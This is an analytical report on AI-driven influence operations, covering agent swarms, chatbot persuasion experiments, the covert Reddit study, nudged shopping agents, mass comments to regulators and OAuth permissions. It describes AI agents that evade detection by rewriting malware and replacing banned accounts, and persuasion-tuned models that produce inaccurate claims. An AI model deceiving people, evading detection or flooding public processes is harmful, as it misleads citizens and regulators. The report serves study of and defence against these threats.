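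A more serious limitation of company reports is that a company can watch only its own models, and the agents in the September campaigns ran on models that their operators had downloaded. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models run locally, and that it doesn't know why these two groups used ChatGPT instead. The operators it catches may therefore be the less careful ones. The low engagement with their campaigns is good evidence about those campaigns, but weaker evidence about campaigns that no AI company can see.

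DiResta, who studies influence operations, concluded in October 2026 that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. The evidence on quantity is fairly good. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. A campaign that publishes more without becoming less believable has cut its costs, but whether it has also gained influence depends on how many people see the extra articles and what they do next.

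### Whether the September campaigns were swarms

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues published their paper in October 2026, a few weeks after the New York Times article. They found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. Two of them, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, had also worked on both the warning in *Science* and *IO Factory*. The finding is more persuasive because they had little reason to play down a threat they had spent so much effort on.

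It seems to contradict the September reports, but much of the conflict comes from the words "fully autonomous". The October paper defines a malicious swarm by five properties, which a system can have to different degrees. A swarm has several agents that coordinate, keep their identities or roles over time, and adapt to what happens. They also act as a group, for instance by dividing up tasks and revising tactics with less human direction than a conventional operation needs. The definition excludes a large volume of AI-written posts and accounts that repost central messages on a schedule.

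The paper also arranges AI-assisted influence operations on a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many accounts have separate identities, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and keep it going through their own feedback.

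The Claude cases that DiResta describes belong on the first level, and the two Chinese groups that OpenAI banned belong on the first or second. The September campaigns are harder to place. They used hundreds of agents, which officials said coordinated their own messages, and the Iranian accounts kept up American identities for some time. These features put the campaigns at least on the second level, and they may belong on the third if, as claimed, agents handled every stage with minimal human interaction.

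Evidence of adaptation is missing. To put a campaign on the third level, an investigator would need records of agents noticing that a message had failed and changing it without a person stepping in. The description "crude" suggests that any such adaptation didn't work very well. IntelEye's agents may also lack a shared aim, since they argued on both sides. On this reading, the September campaigns could meet the October paper's definition of a swarm, which requires only "some degree" of autonomy, without being the fully autonomous swarms for which the paper reports no clear evidence.

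AI agents have already adapted to detection in other covert work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Agents running fake accounts could similarly replace banned accounts and change whatever had given them away. Malware detections and account bans both give agents a clear signal that they have failed. An agent trying to change political opinions gets no such signal, so networks will probably become good at surviving before they become good at persuading. Survival would still make them harder to stop than the Internet Research Agency, which lost its audiences when the platforms suspended its accounts.

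Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect campaigns that mix people and AI to arrive before fully autonomous ones. Software would write and translate the messages and test different versions. Activists, influencers or ordinary supporters would choose which ones to post from their own accounts. Such a campaign would need fewer fake people and would avoid the main weakness of false consensus, because some of the messages would come from real friends.

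## How far one AI-written message or suggestion moves its recipient

A network of fake accounts can post thousands of messages a day, but its influence also depends on e, the average effect of one contact. Several large experiments have measured this effect for AI-written text. Most of them tested conversations with a chatbot, which had much larger effects than a reminder or an advertisement. But the researchers paid participants for their time, and an operator's recipients would have to take part without pay.

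### Conversations about politics

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). People in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The version published in *Science* reports 42,357 participants. The preprint's figure of 76,977 seems to count many of them more than once.

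Conversations with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved participants' agreement by 11.8 points relative to the control group. Some participants read a single 200-word message instead. In the first of the three studies, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than its message, so the message alone must have moved readers by about 7 points. The message's effect is more relevant to an agent that posts or sends messages, since most recipients won't write back. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

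These points measure distance on a scale, whereas the points in the government nudge trials counted people who acted. Someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees. To use such a result as e in the net-effect formula, an operator would also need to know how many people switched from one choice to another.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, tested the harder case of real candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025) and talked to it for roughly six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect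 of traditional advertisements in 2016 and 2020. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The American effects may be smaller because most voters had already made up their minds about Trump. That would also explain why the biggest shifts occur on obscure policy questions, which people have thought about less.

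Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailoring messages to the reader nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The *Science* study had a similar result for tailoring, where giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. The two studies conflict on interaction, but the *Science* study is more convincing because it is much larger, and a small sample can easily miss a gain of 3 points.

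### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training after the main run mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The most useful technique for a small operator was a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agents in the September 2026 campaigns ran on open models, so their operators could have used the same method without any AI company's help.

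The effect also depended on the model's instructions. It was 10.6 points when the model was told to offer facts and evidence, and 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. It was smaller still when the model was told to appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that a model built for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, suspects that a model asked for more and more facts runs out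 of true ones and starts to invent them.

The false claims do not seem to cause the persuasion, however. When told to fabricate information, one model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An operator therefore has little reason either to lie deliberately or to check the model's claims. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

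### Against professional persuaders

A successor study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was human. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results.

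The advantage came from speed and length. The AI wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Social media comments are usually short, so an agent posting them would lose most of this advantage, but it would still argue about as well as a champion debater on thousands of threads at once.

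The researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a conversation can have a small effect that lasts most of a year, but anyone who wants to maintain the initial shift in opinion would have to keep talking to people. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

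### From agreeing to acting

An opinion that fades in months can still matter if the person acts on it the same day. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The control group chatted about something neutral.

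The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Both figures measure action, so they can serve as e in the formula. They are around ten times the effect of the average government nudge.

Information about the issue, the approach that changed opinions most, raised signing by 16.2 points in the second study, the least of eight strategies. Combining all the techniques, such as helping people plan when they would act and asking for small commitments first, raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did, as with reminders.

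Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. But the first study compared only 15 versions of the chatbot, so its measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The difference in who responded is a better reason to treat changing minds and mobilising supporters as separate tasks.

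In the study with professional persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

| What participants experienced | What researchers measured | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
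|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with GPT-4o on a UK policy issue | Agreement, 0 to 100 | about 10 points | 36–42% left after a month |
| Chat with a 2025–26 frontier model on a UK policy issue | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Chat with a pro-Harris model, likely Trump voters | Preference, 0 to 100 | 3.9 points | about a third left after a month |
| Chat about a petition | Share who signed | 12.8 and 19.7 points | one-off act |
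| Chat about a charity | Gift out of £1 | 21 pence | none detected after 4.5 months |

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators later published a list of 13 accounts the researchers had used, which left out any that Reddit had already removed.

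Users of the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the researchers counted these. They randomly assigned posts to receive a generic AI reply, one in the forum's usual style, or one tailored to the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from the person's past posts. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

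The moderators, who learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, made it public in April 2025. The forum required users to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers had not disclosed theirs. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that the risk of AI manipulation justified the study, that asking for consent would have spoiled it, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting. The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models on copies of the forum's threads without posting anything to real users. Reddit threatened legal action, the university reprimanded the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish the study.

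OpenAI's method shows that the researchers could have compared arguments without deceiving anyone, although they couldn't have tested how people respond when they believe a reply is human. The results they got by deceiving people are poor evidence of how persuasive AI is. A delta is a public gesture, often made out of politeness, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's opinion before or after. The posters had also asked others to change their minds, which most people online haven't done. The human rate came from other users' ordinary replies, including careless ones, so it doesn't show how well a person making a comparable effort would have done. An invented trauma can also persuade readers because they trust the supposed victim, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

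The comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is sounder, since the researchers assigned those at random. The experiment is also good evidence that ordinary accounts with no special permissions can argue with people for four months without those people realising they are talking to software.

### Suggestions that lean one way

An AI writing tool can shift the opinions of people who never agreed to a debate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant, built on the now very old model GPT-3 and set up to suggest phrases favouring one side. People with a biased assistant wrote posts closer to its position, and their own opinions leaned the same way in a survey afterwards.

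Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same shift in two experiments with about 2,600 people and a wider range of social issues. Most participants didn't notice the bias. The suggestions shifted participants' views more than reading similar arguments as plain text did, which suggests that taking part in the writing has its own effect. Warning people about the bias before or after the task did not remove the shift.

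These experiments apply to the case where one model shifts many users slightly. No single suggestion is false or persuasive enough to attract attention, and the user can reject any of them. The company that runs the assistant doesn't need to find an audience, because people open the tool to write emails and reports they have to write anyway. The experiments don't show how long the shift lasts. They also don't show whether a commercial assistant leans far enough in one direction to cause it, since the researchers built theirs to be one-sided.

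### People who scroll past

A political message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but stayed for seven on average. This is some evidence that people find such conversations interesting once they have started, but it is little help in estimating how many would start one without payment.

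Suppose an agent invites 10 million people to chat about a petition, and one in 200 accepts. If those 50,000 people respond like the paid participants, the chats produce between about 6,000 and 10,000 extra signatures. A plain message sent to all 10 million, with the 1.4-point effect of the average government nudge, would produce 140,000. For the chatbot to match that, between 7 and 11 per cent of those invited would have to accept. Persuasiveness varies by a few points between chatbots, but uptake can vary a hundredfold. Tappin, who also worked on the chatbot trials, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has concentrated too much on persuasiveness.

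*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter by chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Persuading 40,000 voters would therefore cost $1.9 million to $3 million instead of $4 million. Most of that money goes on getting people's attention, so the total is far higher than the cost of generating the text. The paper concludes that persuasion by chatbot was not yet a substantial threat, but that the risk would probably grow as more people used chatbots.

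Labeling messages as AI-generated is unlikely to make them much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not reduce persuasion, and the voters in the *Nature* study knew from the start that they were talking to an AI.

### When the recipient is another agent

Agents increasingly read product pages and choose for people, and unlike people they don't scroll past what is on the page. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each chose one of two products in six categories. In one version of the shop, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, one product carried a note that it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers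 varied which product was favoured, so the agents would choose it half the time if the preselection or note had no effect.

| | No nudge | Product already selected | "Highest satisfaction" note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched off | 50% | 92% | 96% |
| High reasoning | 49% | 86% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept the default and slightly more likely to follow the note, but models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent, so at least one model could ignore the default entirely.

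Halimeh and colleagues describe the agents as more susceptible than the people in the original human experiment. This is partly less troubling than it sounds, because the user had stated no preference between two similar products and an agent had little else to go on. Choosing the one that customers like best is sensible if the note is true. The experiment doesn't show that such a note would lead an agent to buy something worse or more expensive. The greater risk is that a seller can write one for free, and the agents had no way to check it.

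All six models moved in the same direction, which matters at scale. Suppose a million agents each choose between two equally good products. If their choices are independent, each product gets about 500,000 sales, and chance typically shifts the total by only about 500, because individual differences mostly cancel out. If a badge raises every agent's chance of choosing one product by one percentage point, that product gains 10,000 sales, twenty times the usual variation. The effect of a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of agents, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Human shoppers share biases too, but they differ more in what they notice. Anyone can also test a product page on an exact copy of the model that will later read it, which isn't possible with a human customer.

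The badge stops giving a product an advantage once competing products carry it too. Even before then, it only shifts sales from one tomato product to another, since the shopper was going to buy tomatoes anyway.

Online sellers may already be adapting. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini select or pass over each listing, then trained a second model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The improvement in prediction, measured in bits, shows how much information the text gives about an AI system's decision. The maximum is 1 bit when the two decisions are equally common.

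Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 scored 0.645 bits. Later ones scored 0.143 bits more, which means the typical probability that the second model gave to the correct decision rose from about 78 to 86 per cent. When people judged a sample of the same listings, the text showed no detectable change in how well it predicted their choices. Having AI rewrite old listings raised the score by only 0.019 bits, so the spread of AI-written prose doesn't explain the increase.

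A higher score means that the AI's decision is more predictable, not more favourable. Clearer listings can make bad products easier to reject. The timing also casts some doubt on the idea that sellers were trying to appeal to shopping agents, because the score jumped within months of ChatGPT's release, before ChatGPT could read live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers tried early, saw no benefit and stopped until ChatGPT gained live search in late 2024, after which the score rose again. The later rise fits that explanation better than the first one does.

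Sellers seem to have a reason to continue. Among newer listings that the AI would select, an extra bit was associated with 15.5 per cent more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between sellers and the listing's age. But a good product may be easier to describe clearly, and would sell better whether a person or an AI read the listing.

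## Mass comments sent to regulators

A campaign aimed at a regulator can succeed by convincing a few officials that the public already holds a certain opinion, even if it doesn't change public opinion. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally has to publish a draft of a new regulation, accept written comments from anyone, and explain its final decision in writing.

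An agency may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, but it must respond to the significant points they raise, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. An engineer who shows that a cost estimate is wrong can therefore influence the rule more than a million people who write only that they object.

### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew a record 22 million-plus comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to an investigation by the New York Attorney General (Arbel, 2021).

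About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal. The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment, on companies to run it, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). The companies included "lead generators", which normally collect people's details for marketers. They submitted comments under real people's names without their knowledge or consent, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

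The Attorney General found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud or took a direct part in it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three lead generators paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits.

Most of the other fakes, about 9.3 million, supported net neutrality. One college student in California apparently used software to submit 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. That was 35 per cent of all comments the FCC received, and nearly as many as the industry had bought for $4.2 million.

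The fake comments almost certainly didn't change the outcome. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, and the commission approved it by three votes to two along party lines. More of the fake comments also opposed repeal than supported it. The fakes more plausibly did harm by making the 4 million or so other comments easier to dismiss, though nobody can know how the FCC would have treated those comments on their own.

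### Research on whether comments change rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments with the final versions of more than 30 federal rules. Agencies appeared to change rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This may be because businesses sent more of the technical detail that agencies have to answer. The study provides little direct evidence about mass campaigns, since these rules drew fewer than 60 comments each on average.

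*Lost in the flood?*, by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined mass comment campaigns on Environmental Protection Agency rules and found the agency less responsive to them than to other comments. Both studies are observational, so the campaigns may have asked for changes that the agency was less willing to make anyway. Still, the law would also lead one to expect that repeating a point a million times adds little at a federal agency.

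### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD) regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules to reduce smog from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for zero-emission models, starting at 30 per cent in 2027 and reaching 90 per cent in 2036, and charged them a fee for each gas model they sold. They would not have banned gas heaters or required anyone to replace one.

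The district's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five on 6 June 2025 (South Coast AQMD, *Proposed Amended Rules (PAR) 1111 and 1121*). Eight months later, the Los Angeles Times traced more than 20,000 emails against the rules to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (republished in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

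CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of "advocates". If all the emails were genuine, about 4 per cent of those people sent one. That rate is believable for people who had already shown an interest in such campaigns, so the number of emails alone isn't evidence of fraud.

South Coast AQMD's list of comments helps show how much the campaign changed the apparent balance of opinion. The district grouped most letters from the public into batches. Two batches opposing the rules were far larger than the rest, with 9,331 letters on 13 March and 14,369 on 3 June, three days before the vote, for a total of 23,700. The list doesn't name CiviClick, but these batches match Klink's account of two rounds of outreach. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about 26,400 to 5,900 across all batches, but supporters led by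 about 5,900 to 2,700 when the two large ones are excluded.

Supporters organised mass letters too, including batches of 936 and 624 from Sierra Club members. Other opponents ran their campaigns openly. AAGLA, an association of Los Angeles apartment owners, published an appeal called *ACT NOW* that directed residents to a website where they could send the board a letter and offered businesses a template. Sending a letter in someone else's words is normal in politics, but the CiviClick emails are more troubling because some of the people named on them may never have agreed to send anything.

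### What the district found when it contacted the senders

The number of emails made the district's staff suspicious, because most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

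Staff then wrote to 172 people whose names were on the comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials show that something went wrong, but not how often it happened. Even if the five people who answered were a random sample, the share of false comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't, since a person surprised to hear about a letter may be more likely to reply, or may take the question for a scam and delete it. To estimate the share to within 10 percentage points, the district would need nearly 100 replies, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at the same response rate.

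It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. The headline of the republished investigation calls them "AI-generated", but the article says it is not clear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe and made an investigation more important. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a group of state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate.

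However, AI made no difference to how the emails looked to the board in June 2025. A false comment misleads an official in the same way whether a language model, a template or a marketing employee produced it. AI has more effect on how much the next campaign costs and how easily staff can recognise it.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

Klink made the most direct claim, saying in a sponsored magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". Klink sells campaigns, so this is weak evidence. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. They were better placed to know, but they did not cast the votes, and the district's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign had any effect. Environmental groups also have a motive to believe the emails were decisive, because that would make their defeat look illegitimate.

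The board members gave other reasons. CalMatters (2025) reported that concern about costs drove most of the decision. Supervisor V. Manuel Perez voted "no" because of the burden on homeowners and small businesses, according to his office's statement, *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). The day before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and LAist reported that some members cited the threat as one of their reasons. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, according to Klink.

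The vote followed geography closely. All six members from Orange County and the Inland Empire (the area east of Los Angeles) voted no, along with the member for the western cities of Los Angeles County. Someone who knew the region's politics might have predicted much of this result without knowing about the emails.

Public pressure still seems to have mattered to some members. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town" over the rules, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). He could have got this impression from emails, meetings or neighbours. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* credits the defeat to more than 250 people who "spoke out". That figure is close to the number who joined the hearing and far below the number of emails. More than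 200 people testified at the hearing, many of them in favour of the rules.

A smaller batch of letters was carefully targeted. In May, 127 people sent a form letter, preserved in South Coast AQMD's *URGENT* (2025), that addressed nine board members by name. These included all seven who later voted no on the rules but only two of the five who voted yes. Whoever wrote the letter may have left out the members least likely to change their minds. The votes don't show that the targeting worked, because the seven may already have opposed the rules.

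If one member who voted no had voted yes, the board would have tied six to six and the rules would still have failed. The emails therefore decided the outcome only if they swayed at least two of the seven members who voted no. This is possible, but nobody has identified any member who changed sides because of them. A better test would compare what each member said about the rules before 13 March with how that member voted in June. The emails may have added to the pressure on the board, but the public evidence does not show that they swayed its decision.

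The result also falls short of lasting control, because the board sent the proposals back to a committee and can still vote on new versions. But the delay helped opponents by keeping the existing rules in force, and by spring 2026 the district had not announced when it would return to the subject.

### Why a local board may be easier to move

The FCC majority's position followed party lines, and commissioners don't face voters. Most members of the air district's board are city and county politicians who do, so 20,000 emails can look to them like a warning about the next election as well as an opinion on water heaters. The number of decision-makers doesn't explain the difference between the two cases, because the FCC had only five commissioners and a single changed vote would have stopped the repeal.

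An extra 20,000 comments would be extraordinary for a board used to single digits, but an agency that has already received millions would hardly notice them. The board's members can also reject a proposal without writing the kind of detailed justification that a federal agency must defend in court, which makes blocking a new rule easier than passing one. An operator with modest resources would therefore do better to look for a body with a few undecided members, little experience of mass campaigns and a close vote.

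Similar campaigns have reached other local bodies. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick also had a role in that campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on emails opposing air-quality rules said they had never sent them. The firm behind those emails, Speak4, advertises its use of AI. Takemura cites other news outlets for both cases. Neither case shows that the emails changed a decision.

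### Exhausting the people who have to read everything

Large numbers of comments can also influence a decision without persuading anyone, by using up the time of the staff who must read them. Großmann observes that friction used to keep such mass commenting rare. AI removes that friction.

The time an agency needs to review mass comments depends on how much they differ. Suppose it receives 20,000 comments. If they are identical, software can group them and an employee can read just one. If each is worded differently, an employee who spends three minutes on each will need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. If each also raises its own technical objection that takes an hour to check, checking them all will take 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. The agency can't safely skip this work, because one of the objections might be significant and a court could later find that the agency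 ignored it.

Language models make this third kind of flood much easier to produce. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments received, and people asked to tell them from human-written comments did about as well as they would have by guessing. Weiss then told the agency about them so that it could disregard them.

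Mass comments are not always fraudulent. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing projects and automatically sends their objection to every project under review. Each objection may come from a real person who means it, but planning officers would receive far more objections than that person would have had time to write. Any delay this causes helps people who want nothing built.

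The evidence that mass comments exhaust regulators is weaker than the evidence that they use false names, because nobody has measured how many decisions the comments have delayed. In the California district, though, the emails took little work to send and much more to investigate. The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people and still couldn't say how many of the emails were genuine.

### What agencies can do about it

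Grouping near-identical letters works well for detecting templates but poorly when a model rewrites each letter. The air district therefore also reviewed language patterns and metadata, the technical information attached to each email. According to Planning Magazine, it has considered a secure online portal and a requirement that commenters prove they are human. These measures would make it harder to use false names, though an AI agent with access to a real person's mailbox could still click a confirmation link.

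Some planners prefer lighter checks, such as asking for a postcode. That would deter a careless sender, but the lead generators in the net neutrality case already had real people's personal details. People who can't attend a meeting because of a disability, caring duties or shift work can take part by commenting online. Kelly Hickler, a planner who has written guidance on the subject, worries that stricter checks will put some of them off because they fear data leaks. Plummer calls the result a "race to the bottom", in which fake comments make all comments less credible and the safeguards discourage real people from writing.

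In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill to let public agencies ignore comments generated by AI. It would establish that AI systems and autonomous agents are not "members of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings and public records. Cabaldon argues that the effort of commenting used to show how much someone cared, and that AI removes this signal. Agencies would still have to identify which comments came from AI. The bill also leaves unresolved the harder case of a resident who holds a sincere opinion and asks an assistant to write it down.

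Großmann suggests that AI developers and institutions work together directly if agents begin to overwhelm public submission systems. A developer could notice one customer requesting thousands of versions of the same letter long before an agency received enough of them to see a pattern. Such cooperation wouldn't help against models that operators run on their own computers.

Agencies can also stop using the number of comments to judge public opinion. The air district's board could have surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen residents and, if most had answered, learned what people in the region thought to within about 3 percentage points. The 20,000 emails couldn't show that even if all were genuine, because the campaign chose whom to ask. The board could then have used the comments for what they suit better, such as finding a cost that its staff had missed.

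## What permissions check when an agent uses calendars, mail and public accounts

Anyone who can send an email can join a mass comment campaign, but an AI agent that works inside someone's calendar or mailbox needs that person's permission. Many large online services handle this through OAuth, a standard that lets people delegate part of their access without giving away their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in to a server that the site trusts, and the server gives the printing service an access token, a string of characters that represents the limited access the customer has allowed.

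For an assistant that creates events in Google Calendar, the steps are:

1. The assistant requests one or more permission scopes. A permission scope is the statement of which data an application may reach and what it may do with them.
2. Google shows the user a consent screen, where the user approves each scope separately, according to Google's *How user authorization works*.
3. Google issues an access token, and the assistant looks up which scopes the user actually granted.
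4. The assistant sends the token along with a request to create an event on a particular calendar.
5. Google checks which account the token belongs to (identity), whether the scope covers creating events (operation), and whether that account may write to that calendar (resource). If all of these match, Google creates the event.

If the token expires, the assistant can request a new one, usually without the user doing anything. Google lists this step as part of the normal process.

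Step 5 checks each action separately, so the thousandth invitation passes as easily as the first. Google does limit how many messages and requests an account can send, but those limits aren't part of what the user agrees to on the consent screen.

### What a scope leaves out

Google describes a scope as a line of text containing the name of the application, the kind of data and the level of access. It describes one Gmail scope, gmail.send, as "Send email on your behalf". That description doesn't specify who may receive the messages, how many people they may go to, or what they are for, so an agent needs the same permission to reply to a dentist as to send an appeal to a thousand voters.

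Google sorts Gmail permissions, called scopes, into three classes by sensitivity. Sending email is in the middle class. Reading the labels and headers of a user's messages, but not their bodies, is in the strictest class, and an application that stores such data on its servers must go through a security assessment. This order makes more sense if the main danger is a leak of the user's private data than if it is the effect on the people who receive the messages. An agent that can send mail but not read it learns almost nothing about its user, yet it can contact anyone whose address it has.

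Calendar permissions also affect people who did not grant them. Google's *CalendarScopes* lists 17 scopes, ranging from seeing when a user is free to seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access. One intermediate scope covers creating and changing events on calendars the user owns. That is enough to invite guests who never saw the consent screen, and the event then appears on each guest's main calendar, according to Google's *Create events*.

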